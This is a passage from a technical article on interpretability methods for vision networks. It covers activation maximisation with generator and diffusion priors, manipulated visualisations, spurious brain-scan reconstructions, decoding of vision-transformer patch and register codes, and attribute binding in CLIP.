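But the components can't determine that a head belongs on a neck. They contain nothing learned from photographs, and enlarging a component treats a head-shaped patch the same way whether it is above or below the body. In the four-pixel strip, reversing the gradient from 1, 1, −1, −1 to −1, −1, 1, 1 reverses the change without altering its strength. If DAS repeatedly puts heads on necks, the knowledge of where heads go must come from CLIP. So must the knowledge that the sky goes above a volcano, though the shifts may help keep the volcano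 near the centre.

Results from AlexNet support this division. Singh and Namboodiri's search also built broad shapes before fine detail, but the parts were still scattered in images reconstructed from the fully connected layers. Networks trained on images and text, as CLIP was, also did far better than ordinary classifiers on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams, which require using how the pieces are arranged. So CLIP's codes may contain more information about the arrangement than AlexNet's do.

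The comparison is confounded because DAS also uses shifts, noise and a different objective. Fort and Whitaker conclude that all recognition models probably have some latent ability to generate images, but their text-to-image results come only from CLIP models, some of which worked badly. Running DAS on AlexNet's fully connected codes would show how much of the improvement comes from the search and how much from the network.

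## Adding an image generator, and telling its contribution from the network's

Unlike the components in Direct Ascent Synthesis, a generator trained on photographs contains information about where a head goes, so a search limited to images it can produce will usually return whole birds. Researchers began running activation maximisation this way in 2016, and the images became far more coherent. But a correctly placed beak no longer shows that the network under study has learned where beaks go, because the placement may come from the generator.

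### Searching over a generator's input

For their generator, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used the sharp decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained on fc6 codes. The search looks for

ŷ = arg max [Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where y is a code of 4,096 numbers, G(y) is the picture the generator draws from it, and Φ_h is the response of the chosen unit h. The penalty on large codes is small, with λ = 0.005. Each step of the search works as follows:

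1. The generator turns the current code into a picture.
2. The network under study computes the unit's response to that picture.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit through the picture to the generator's input.
4. The search moves the code uphill, then clips each number to between 0 and three standard deviations, a range measured on real photographs.

The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout. Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for the search and kept those that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it excited its unit.

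Nguyen and colleagues also compared generators trained on different layers, and the ranking was the reverse of the one for inversion. Convolutional codes give the best reconstructions of photographs, but searching over them filled the pictures with repeated fragments. Searching over fc6 or fc7 codes gave much more coherent objects. They suggest this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only one region. When the code comes from a photograph, its cells already encode a consistent arrangement, such as a single robin, and inversion only has to recover it. A search that starts from nothing has to create a consistent arrangement, which is harder with a convolutional code than with an fc6 code, where a single number can affect the whole picture.

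### Networks trained on cut-up photographs

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a classifier captures a great deal of global structure even at its last layer. To check that the structure didn't come from the generator, they trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered copies of the same photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined them in random order for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the picture for the third.

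The generator was the same as before, trained on normal photographs. For units trained on ordinary classes, it often drew coherent objects with realistic colours. For units trained on altered classes, it drew cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail. So the generator doesn't force every picture to be coherent, and the units influenced the layout.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. Its networks were trained to tell whole birds from cut-up ones, which rewarded sensitivity to how the parts were arranged, or at least to the seams between the quarters. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on that task. If a unit in one of them responds equally to whole and jumbled birds, the generator can still draw a whole bird by default, even though it can draw jumbled birds when a unit responds more strongly to them.

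Another experiment used only real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that some units gave patches of texture instead of whole objects. For five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", they moved the photographs that showed a standard view of the whole object into separate classes. After retraining, the new "school bus" unit gave an entire bus with wheels and windows, while the unit for the remaining photographs still gave partial views. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown the standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", which had given good pictures from the start. Both units used the same generator, so the layout depended on what the unit had learned.

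The generator, trained only on ImageNet, also produced convincing scenes for an AlexNet trained on different data to sort photographs into 205 types of place. ImageNet does include classes such as "prison" and "movie theater", so interiors weren't entirely new to the generator. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although both classify images more accurately than the AlexNet variant used to train the generator. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the difference in architecture or weaker gradients in deeper networks. An incoherent picture from this method therefore isn't good evidence that a network has learned less about objects.

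### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The 2016 method kept drawing nearly the same composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gave close-ups against a green background, much like the nine photographs that excited the unit most. Ordinary photographs of cardoons vary far more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Clune and colleagues replaced the search for one best code with a procedure that wanders among good ones:

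h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(class | G(h))/∂h + noise

Here h is the code, and R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that turns an unlikely code into a more typical one. The ε₁ term pulls h towards the codes of generic images, the ε₂ term pulls it towards the chosen class, and the noise keeps it moving. Setting ε₁ to zero and searching over pixels gives the unrecognisable patterns of the earlier fooling experiments. Making ε₁ too large gives generic pictures that have little to do with the class.

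The version that worked best used the generator and AlexNet together as R, instead of a separate network. The generator produced a picture from h, and AlexNet computed the picture's fc6 code, which served as R(h). This gave much more varied pictures. For one hidden unit known as a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. But AlexNet now helped define what counts as a typical picture and was often also the network under study, which makes the generator's contribution harder to separate from the network's.

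The class term can be replaced with another network's output, which is why the method is called "plug and play". With a captioning network, the method drew different pictures for "oranges" and "a pile of oranges". It did badly on people and giraffes, which weren't categories in the generator's training set, and it sometimes drew unrecognisable pictures that scored well for their captions. A failure to draw a giraffe could easily be mistaken for a gap in the captioning network's knowledge when the generator caused it.

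### Exciting a feature while staying close to natural images

Diffusion models can supply a much better prior than the 2016 generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to visualise features, and define what the pictures should be before choosing a way to make them. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) a feature's response to image x. They look for a distribution q whose average response is at least m and which is otherwise as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

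KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q

which is zero when the distributions match and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where a higher target m requires a larger β. Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and the feature is a beak detector.

| Image | Response | Share at β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
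| No bird | 0 | 90% | 54% | 11% | 0.2% |
| One bird | 2 | 9.99% | 45% | 64% | 11% |
| Crammed with beaks | 5 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 26% | 89% |

At β = 0, each kind of picture is as common as it is among natural images. A moderate β produces mostly single birds, but at β = 3 pictures crammed with extra beaks become the most common, although only one natural image in 10,000 looks like that. Even a perfect model of natural images therefore prevents extra beaks only up to a certain β.

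Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint because only the average response has to reach m. A hard constraint would keep only images above a threshold, as researchers do when they look up a feature's strongest examples in a dataset. Many of those images may lie just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change much of the set. For the same average response, the soft constraint's distribution is never further from p in KL divergence than the hard constraint's.

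#### The case against hand-made penalties

Activation maximisation with a penalty R looks for the image with the highest s(x) − λR(x). That image is also the most probable one under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). Choosing a penalty therefore assumes that natural images have probabilities proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Under total variation, the most natural image would be a single flat colour. Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting image mixes what the feature responds to with effects of the penalty, such as too much smoothness.

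They also object to searching for a single best image, because that image can be atypical even under the right distribution. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 60 heads. An image in which every region excites the feature as much as possible may be atypical in the same way.

Their demonstration on a toy distribution is weaker than their argument. The penalty there favored points higher on the plot, regardless of where the distribution was concentrated. It was bound to do badly, whereas total variation at least captures something true about photographs.

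#### EnergyDPS and its results

Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each step, the model estimates the finished image, and the method slightly changes the current noisy image in the direction that makes the feature respond more strongly to this estimate. The method only approximates the ideal distribution, because the exact correction requires a quantity that generally can't be computed.

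Zhou and colleagues tested it on DINOv3 ResNeXt, a convolutional network, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw the feature. They tuned the methods to excite each feature about equally, and four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. These are the results for 100 random features:

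| Method | Average response | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.88 |

(The human ratings here are averages over all four people. The paper's main table gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the first three people only.)

The raters disagreed widely. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The quality score also favours any method that starts from a model of natural images, whether or not its pictures describe the feature correctly. Nobody knows the correct description of these features, so a clear shared concept isn't necessarily the right one.

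Much of the arrangement in these pictures comes from the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues reduce a feature's responses on a 16×16 grid to a single score, 0.3 times the highest response plus 0.7 times the average. Rearranging the responses on the grid doesn't change the score. Each response may depend on the arrangement within its own receptive field, but the score doesn't directly reward any layout beyond that.

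In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second target, similarity to a fixed caption, and increased it from 4 to 41 while the feature's response stayed between 16 and 18. The subject of the picture changed completely. They take this as a warning against adding outside targets, but it also means that very different pictures can excite the feature about equally. They acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

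### When the visualisation and the unit come apart

A picture can excite a unit and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder wants.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by activation maximisation. Three more units then combine these, with k a large constant:

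B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A responds just as F does. During activation maximisation E = 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though the unit responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a fixed filter. Altering every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

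A different trick needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually excite units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay silent until activations reach the level synthesised images produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Both tricks require someone to alter the network, so they matter mainly to an auditor who receives a model from its maker. Both also exploit visible differences between synthesised images and photographs, so a good generator should make them harder to carry out. However, a builder could train the first trick's classifier on the generator's pictures too.

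#### Ordinary networks

To look for a similar separation in an unaltered Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues synthesised an image for each class and compared each layer's responses to that image with its responses to photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where responses to a synthesised cat and a photographed cat differed about as much as responses to photographs of a cat and a pizza. It rose only in the last third.

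Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong for the later layers, where the similarity was well above zero, but the result does show that exciting the right output doesn't require the usual intermediate steps. They used Olah and colleagues' method, which has no trained generator. A generator's pictures would probably score higher because they look like photographs, whether or not the unit determined their layout. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check doesn't guarantee a reliable method.

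#### What the strongest response can't tell us

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's response to a new image. They treat the unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1, and assume the user knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest responses and what those responses are. Guessing halfway between the two responses is then never wrong by more than half the difference between them. No other rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error if the only other thing the user knows is that f is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way.

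Two units could both respond most to a whole bird, at 1, and least to a blank image, at 0, while one responds to a jumbled bird at 0.01 and the other at 0.99. Their visualisations would show the same whole bird, so no one could tell from the pictures which unit depends on how the bird's parts are arranged.

Adding assumptions about f helps surprisingly little. Even when f is just a weighted sum of its inputs, the guarantee holds only if there is one input. If the response can change only slowly as the image changes, the user can at least tell whether a new response will be closer to the top or the bottom.

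The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't show that visualisations mislead people about typical trained units, and researchers usually have more than two images to work from. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, then testing these by other means, including real photographs.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

A strong generator can cause problems in inversion too, even though the result can be checked against the original image. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to reconstruct what people see from scans of their brain activity. In these attempts, a regression model translates the scan into features of an artificial network, and a generator then turns those features into a picture.

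Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods that use CLIP features and diffusion models. In the original researchers' tests on the Natural Scenes Dataset, both methods produced realistic pictures with the right kind of subject. When Shirakawa and colleagues applied them to scans of people viewing images from categories absent in training, the pictures stayed realistic but resembled the viewed images much less. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures of something else.

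Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the measurements across the test images, separately for each point in the brain, so that the combined pattern no longer matched any image. One of the methods had originally generated five pictures per scan and shown the one most similar to the photograph. When they selected pictures the same way using the shuffled scans, they still found convincing matches, though these examples don't establish how often such matches occur.

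The dataset helps explain them. Its images fall into about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test images come from the same groups as the training images. A linear regression can predict only weighted sums of the feature vectors it saw in training:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the training vectors and the scan determines the weights. If the training vectors cover only a few directions, every prediction falls among them, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. When they removed a whole group from training, the predicted features often never matched that group. They conclude that the methods largely sort scans into familiar categories and leave the generator to invent the rest. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes the extreme case, in which the output no longer depends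 on the scan and becomes the generator's typical picture of the category.

The generator was only part of the problem. An older method from the same research group, which matches VGG19 features and also uses a trained generator, gave faithful results on both datasets, including the shapes. Shirakawa and colleagues also gave each method the true features of the original image instead of features decoded from brain activity. The older method came close to the original, while the CLIP-based ones produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, an error that better brain scanning could not fix.

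### Why every inversion needs a prior

Researchers who use generators reply, with good reason, that every method has to assume something about images, because a search without any prior returns noise. Nguyen and colleagues treat the earlier penalties as crude priors in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, and Zhou and colleagues make the same point about total variation. On this view, researchers are choosing between a good model of natural images and a bad one.

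Shirakawa and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. They inverted the same VGG19 features with three priors. A plain pixel search recovered images reasonably well up to about the 11th of the 19 layers. An untrained network used as a weak prior extended this to the 13th, and a trained generator to the 15th. A stronger prior can therefore recover information in the features that a weaker one misses.

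The reply establishes that some prior is necessary, but not that any particular beak came from the code.

### Controls

A useful control is to scramble the features and keep everything else the same. In inversion, this means shuffling each feature across images, as Shirakawa and colleagues did with brain scans. In activation maximisation, it can mean using a network with random weights. If the pictures remain just as coherent, their coherence isn't evidence about the features. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, stress that if the best results were selected, the control must include the same selection. If one random picture in 50 would pass as a match, the best of 20 random pictures would pass 33% of the time.

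They measure the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of a result when the reconstruction is genuine by its probability when it isn't. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, so realism gives a ratio of only 1.06. Picking the original image out of 100 candidates might succeed 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% with a spurious one, a ratio of 90.

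The wrong candidates have to be hard to reject. If there are only two categories and the reconstruction shows only the category, choosing between the original and one random alternative succeeds 75% of the time. To test arrangement, the alternatives should contain the same parts in other positions. The comparison also needs a measure that the reconstruction method didn't optimise. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite pictures rebuilt from CLIP features that were matched to the right original 75% of the time when similarity was measured with CLIP, but hardly more often than chance when it was measured by pixel correlation.

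Another control keeps the features the same and swaps the generator. As with Bordes and colleagues' repeated samples, differences between the images are easier to interpret than similarities, because both generators may have learned the usual layout from photographs. A generator trained on upside-down or cut-up photographs would provide a more informative test. If the birds still came out upright and whole, their arrangement would almost certainly have come from the features.

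One can also keep the same generator and use originals unlike its training data, such as the geometric shapes or a bird with its beak above its eyes. If the beak returns to its usual place in the reconstruction, the code may have lost its position, or the generator may be unable to draw such a bird. Reconstructing the image from an earlier layer, where the position is known to survive, would help to tell which, but would require a generator trained for that layer on the same photographs.

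## Reconstruction from vision transformers: a grid of codes against a single vector

A vision transformer computes, in a single layer, some codes that correspond to a location in the image and some that don't. In AlexNet, the grid disappeared only in the fully connected layers, so reconstructions from those layers could lose the image's arrangement because the grid is missing or because the image has passed through more layers. With a transformer, researchers can decode both kinds of code from the same layer and compare the pictures.

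### Patch codes and summary codes

DINOv2-B, the network in most of this work, cuts a 224×224 photograph into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a code of 768 numbers, adds a signal that marks the patch's position, and updates the codes repeatedly by attention. The output is 256 codes in the same order as the patches, or 196,608 numbers. The photograph has only 150,528 pixel values, so the grid is large enough to hold it.

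The network also computes a few codes that belong to no patch. The class token starts from the same learned values for every photograph, collects information from the patches by attention, and usually serves as a summary of the image. Register tokens work the same way. Newer versions of DINOv2 have four, which store information about the whole image that would otherwise tend to cause artefacts in the patch codes. CLIP's image vector also summarises the image without a grid.

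In practice, a transformer's grid seems to be a map of the image, as AlexNet's is, even though attention lets any patch code take in information from anywhere in the picture. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* displays single channels of such a grid as small pictures, which look like the original photograph. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, found that the codes of two DINOv2 patches are steadily less similar the farther apart the patches are.

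### Decoding a frozen grid

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained decoders for three transformers without changing the transformers. They call a frozen encoder with a trained decoder a representation autoencoder. The decoder is another transformer, which turns each patch code back into a patch of pixels. They trained it with pixel, feature and adversarial losses, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their 2016 decoder.

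For comparison, they used SD-VAE, the autoencoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion made standard. Its encoder and decoder train together to reproduce images.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Reconstruction score (rFID) | Labels right with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | Reproduce images | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE-B | Fill in hidden patches | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | Match images with captions, among other tasks | 0.53 | 79.1% |
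| DINOv2-B | Give altered copies of an image similar codes | 0.49 | 84.5% |

Lower scores are better, so all three frozen encoders beat the one built for reconstruction. Many researchers had expected the opposite. Earlier papers argued that encoders trained to capture meaning play down low-level detail and allow only a reconstruction with the right general subject. This was reasonable, because DINOv2's training randomly changes a photograph's colours and rewards the network for computing similar codes anyway, and a feature that doesn't vary with colour can't be used to recover it. Evidently the training left the patch codes far from invariant to colour.

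The comparison is generous to the frozen encoders, however. SD-VAE compresses a 256×256 image into a 32×32 grid with four numbers per cell, or 4,096 numbers. DINOv2-B uses 48 times as many. The result refutes the idea that its features lack detail, but not the idea that SD-VAE packs detail more efficiently. (Size isn't everything. The small version of DINOv2 has half as many numbers per patch and still scored 0.52.)

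#### What the score measures

The score is the Fréchet inception distance between the reconstructions and the originals, here the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. A classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of features. The distance then compares the means m and covariance matrices C of the two sets of lists:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the originals had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the reconstructions had 10.5 and 2.5, the distance would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

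The formula never compares a reconstruction with its own original. A decoder that returned the validation photographs in shuffled order, producing a bus from the code for a flamingo, would still score 0. The score can therefore show that the reconstructions look like photographs as a group, but it is little help in judging whether a particular bird is in the right place.

That requires a measure that compares each picture with its original. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained similar decoders and also reported their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(1/error), where the error is the mean squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Their decoder for DINOv2's patch codes reached 19.5 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 0.11. Judging by the standard deviations they use for ImageNet's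 colours, a picture filled with the average colour would score around 13 decibels, so the decoder's squared error is about a fifth of that picture's. A sharp picture with its parts in the wrong places would usually do worse than the flat one, as the pixel search did on AlexNet, so most large structures must be roughly where they belong. But a picture at 19.5 decibels is not a close copy, and fine detail clearly differs.

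### Right places, wrong colours

A decoder trained on ImageNet could have learned where things usually are in ImageNet photographs. Calvo-González and Fleuret report a small test of this in an appendix. They took frames from PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, encoded them with DINOv2 and decoded them with Zheng and colleagues' decoder. The shapes came out in the right places, but the block and the robot had the wrong colours.

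These are only a handful of example frames, but the layout must have come from the patch codes, because nothing in ImageNet could have taught the decoder where the block was in a given frame. It is less clear why the colours shifted. Calvo-González and Fleuret attribute the shift to the difference between computer graphics and photographs. DINOv2's codes may determine colour only loosely, with the decoder filling in the rest from its training data, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders coloured the sky and grass from greyscale features. Or the codes may contain the colours in a form that this decoder never learned to decode. Training a decoder on PushT frames would help to distinguish these explanations.

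### From 256 codes to 32

Calvo-González and Fleuret also asked whether the grid is needed. They trained a network called FlatDINO to compress the 256 patch codes into 32 tokens of 128 numbers each, arranged in a list rather than a grid. They trained a second network to recover the 256 patch codes from the list, and used Zheng and colleagues' decoder to turn the recovered codes into pixels.

The reconstruction score rose only from 0.62 for the uncompressed codes to 0.77. With 64 numbers per token, it was 0.87. Zheng and colleagues report 0.49 for the same uncompressed codes, so scores from different papers aren't exactly comparable.

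To see what each token did, they set it to zero and measured which recovered patch codes changed, on average, across 10,000 photographs. Most tokens affected one compact region, the same one in every photograph. One token affected the whole picture, mainly the background. The network had thus rebuilt a rough map by mostly dividing the picture into areas, although it could have used one token for the bird and another for the branch.

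Calvo-González and Fleuret offer an explanation based on redundancy. Describing 95% of the variation in DINOv2's patch codes takes 594 of their 768 dimensions, compared with 21 of 588 for raw pixel patches, so a single code can't be compressed much. But neighbouring codes resemble one another, so merging them is the most efficient way to save space.

Quality fell sharply with only 16 tokens, most of which covered horizontal stripes instead of compact regions. At the same total of 2,048 numbers, 64 tokens scored 0.96, 32 tokens 0.97 and 16 tokens 1.19 (lower is better). Stripes may work less well because they stretch across the whole picture and join distant patches, which have less in common.

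FlatDINO preserves the spatial arrangement of the patches without a grid because it was trained to reconstruct each patch code in its original cell. Its tokens have a fixed order, so a token's position in the list can represent a position in the image. AlexNet's first fully connected layer could also have preserved the arrangement, but the network was trained only to predict the correct labels.

### Comparing encoders with one design of decoder

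*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* trains a separate decoder for each of many encoders, using the same design and the same 115,000 photographs. The decoders minimise squared error, so they blur whatever the codes leave undetermined. They also receive each patch code rescaled to length 1, which discards its overall strength.

The main comparison is between SigLIP, which was trained only to match images with captions, and SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden patches and give consistent codes to different views of an image. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at every resolution tested, probably because filling in a hidden patch requires details that captions seldom include, such as where everything is and what the background looks like. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of these extra tasks, because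 SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP2 on captions in many languages.

Higher resolution also helped. A 16×16 patch covers a 32nd of the width of a 512-pixel image, compared with a 14th of a 224-pixel image, so each code describes a smaller part of the scene. The improvement doesn't come from having more numbers per pixel, since each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values and gets a code of 768 numbers at any resolution. In the wider comparison, several of the best encoders also had the largest inputs, such as SAM with 1,024 pixels, so it is hard to separate the effect of their training from that of their resolution.

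#### Changing colours without moving anything

The same work gives a clear example of how a grid separates what a patch looks like from where it is. Take a photograph and a copy in which the red and blue channels have changed places. Encode both, and look for one matrix Q that turns each patch code f of the original into the matching patch code f* of the copy:

minimise Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², subject to QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

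The condition QᵀQ = I makes Q a rotation or reflection, which changes the direction of a code but not its length. The condition QQ = I means that applying Q twice restores the original code, just as swapping red and blue twice restores the picture. If a patch code had only two numbers, 3 for red and 1 for blue, Q would turn (3, 1) into (1, 3), and a second application would turn it back.

The researchers estimated Q from 1,024 photographs. When they applied it to the code of a new photograph and decoded the result, they got nearly the same picture as when they swapped the photograph's colours before encoding and decoding it. The decoder had not been trained with Q, so it can't have learned the swap. The two conditions did not force the result either, because an unrestricted matrix fitted to the same data had almost the same structure.

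Q acts on each patch code separately and in the same way, so it moves no information between patches and the objects stay where they are. Fading the blue channel also corresponded to a matrix, and applying that matrix repeatedly faded the blue further. Colouring a greyscale photograph corresponded to a matrix too, at least for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky.

Moving a bird to the left requires changing which cells contain its codes, which no single matrix applied to every cell can do. A summary vector has to encode colour and position in the same numbers, and a decoder has to learn how they are combined.

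### What four register tokens contain

Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder that received only the four register tokens. Its pictures had some of the right colours and textures, such as grass or cloud, but most of the objects and the layout were gone.

Four registers contain 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered rough positions from only 1,000 in AlexNet's last layer, so size can't be the reason that the registers lack layout. A more plausible reason is that they sit beside 256 patch codes that already record it, and nothing in training required a second copy. (The decoders differ too, so a better one might find more in the registers.)

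To find out what registers add, Drexlin and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predict simple properties of an image from DINOv2's codes. The average of all the patch codes explained 73.5% of the variation in average colour, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. For the broad pattern of light and dark areas, the patch average explained only 3.8%, or 6.8% with the registers. Averaging the patches discards their arrangement in the grid, and the registers restored little of that information.

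Adding registers to the full grid of patch codes improved the pictures a little:

| Encoder | Decoder's input | rFID | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.49 |
| DINOv2 | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.73 |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.30 |
| DINOv3 | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.54 |

In a separate analysis of 5,000 photographs, 43% of the reduction in squared error came from a more accurate average colour. The rest came from more accurate variation within the picture, so registers affect more than the overall tint.

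Drexlin and colleagues then kept a photograph's patch codes fixed and replaced its registers. When the new registers came from a recoloured version of the same photograph, the average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the recoloured version. When they came from a different photograph, such as towers in daylight for a city at dusk, the scene stayed recognisable but took on some of the other's appearance. In 19 of 20 such trials, the brightness moved towards that of the other photograph. The layout could hardly change, because this decoder draws each patch of pixels at the position of its patch code. The result shows that the decoder takes part of the colour from the registers even when it has the whole grid of patch codes.

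### CLIP's vector and the two cubes

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained a strong generator, unCLIP, to invert CLIP's single image vector. It uses a diffusion model to draw several images from the same vector. The researchers compared these images, as Bordes and colleagues had, to see what stays the same and what varies.

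The variations kept the subject and the style but changed shapes and orientations. All versions of a surrealist painting had a clock, for example. Ramesh and colleagues also simplified the vectors by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. With 20 directions, a decoded picture showed food and perhaps a container, and with more it showed tomatoes and a bottle. They needed only 319 of the 1,024 dimensions to reproduce the vectors almost exactly.

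Another test used a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" attached to it. CLIP labelled it an iPod with near certainty, but the decoder produced images of apples and never an iPod. As with the blue apple that AlexNet classified as a croquet ball, the code held information that was missing from the label.

The vector worked less well for images with several objects. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, unCLIP often mixed up the colours, and did so more often than a similar generator that worked from the caption alone. Reconstructions from the vectors of real images also mixed up objects and their attributes, so the problem wasn't only in interpreting the caption. Ramesh and colleagues suggested that CLIP's vector doesn't explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object. This is known as the binding problem, and it is a simple case of arrangement in which all the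 parts are present but attached to the wrong things. They also gave the decoder the caption, hoping this would help, but it made little difference.

### Is the binding missing or hard to read?

Tests of CLIP seem to confirm their suggestion. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP computer-generated scenes of two objects, each with a correct caption and one in which the colours or other attributes were swapped. CLIP matched the scene to the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

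But this test involves two vectors, one for the image and one for the caption, and either could be at fault. So Koishigarina and colleagues tested the image vector alone. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour from the vector. The classifiers were right 96% of the time on new scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They were right 95% of the time on scenes of animals, even after the researchers made sure that an attribute couldn't be guessed from the animal's position.

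A vector that only listed the two colours in the scene would let a classifier guess right about half the time, so the one-in-eight chance of a blind guess among eight colours is too low a baseline. For a better baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes present, and classifiers on those image vectors reached 66%. The gap between 66% and 96% is good evidence that CLIP's vector contains the binding.

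Accuracy in recovering the information fell to around 60% in crowded scenes. Still, with up to 35 objects in view, a classifier could tell more than 80% of the time whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. A plain list of colours and shapes would be almost the same with or without that sphere.

Multiplying every caption vector by one fitted matrix, with CLIP unchanged, raised the share of correct choices on the caption test to between 94% and 97%. The gains were smaller on benchmarks with real photographs. On one that swaps parts of the caption, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%. So the image and caption vectors both contain the binding, but CLIP's training never made them encode it in the same way.

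#### Why a probe can succeed where a decoder fails

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that the vector of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector for each object. On the animal scenes, such sums accounted for up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors and 86% in DINOv2's. A scene can also be edited through its vector. When the vector for a red cube was subtracted from the scene's vector and the one for a blue cube was added, classifiers identified the edited scene correctly 98% of the time.

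Each object's vector is in turn roughly the sum of its attributes, and this is where the binding nearly disappears. If the vector for a red cube were exactly "red" plus "cube", then a red cube with a blue sphere would have the same sum as a blue cube with a red sphere. Only a part specific to the combination can distinguish them. An invented code with five numbers shows how this could work:

| | Red | Blue | Cube | Sphere | Combination |
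|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
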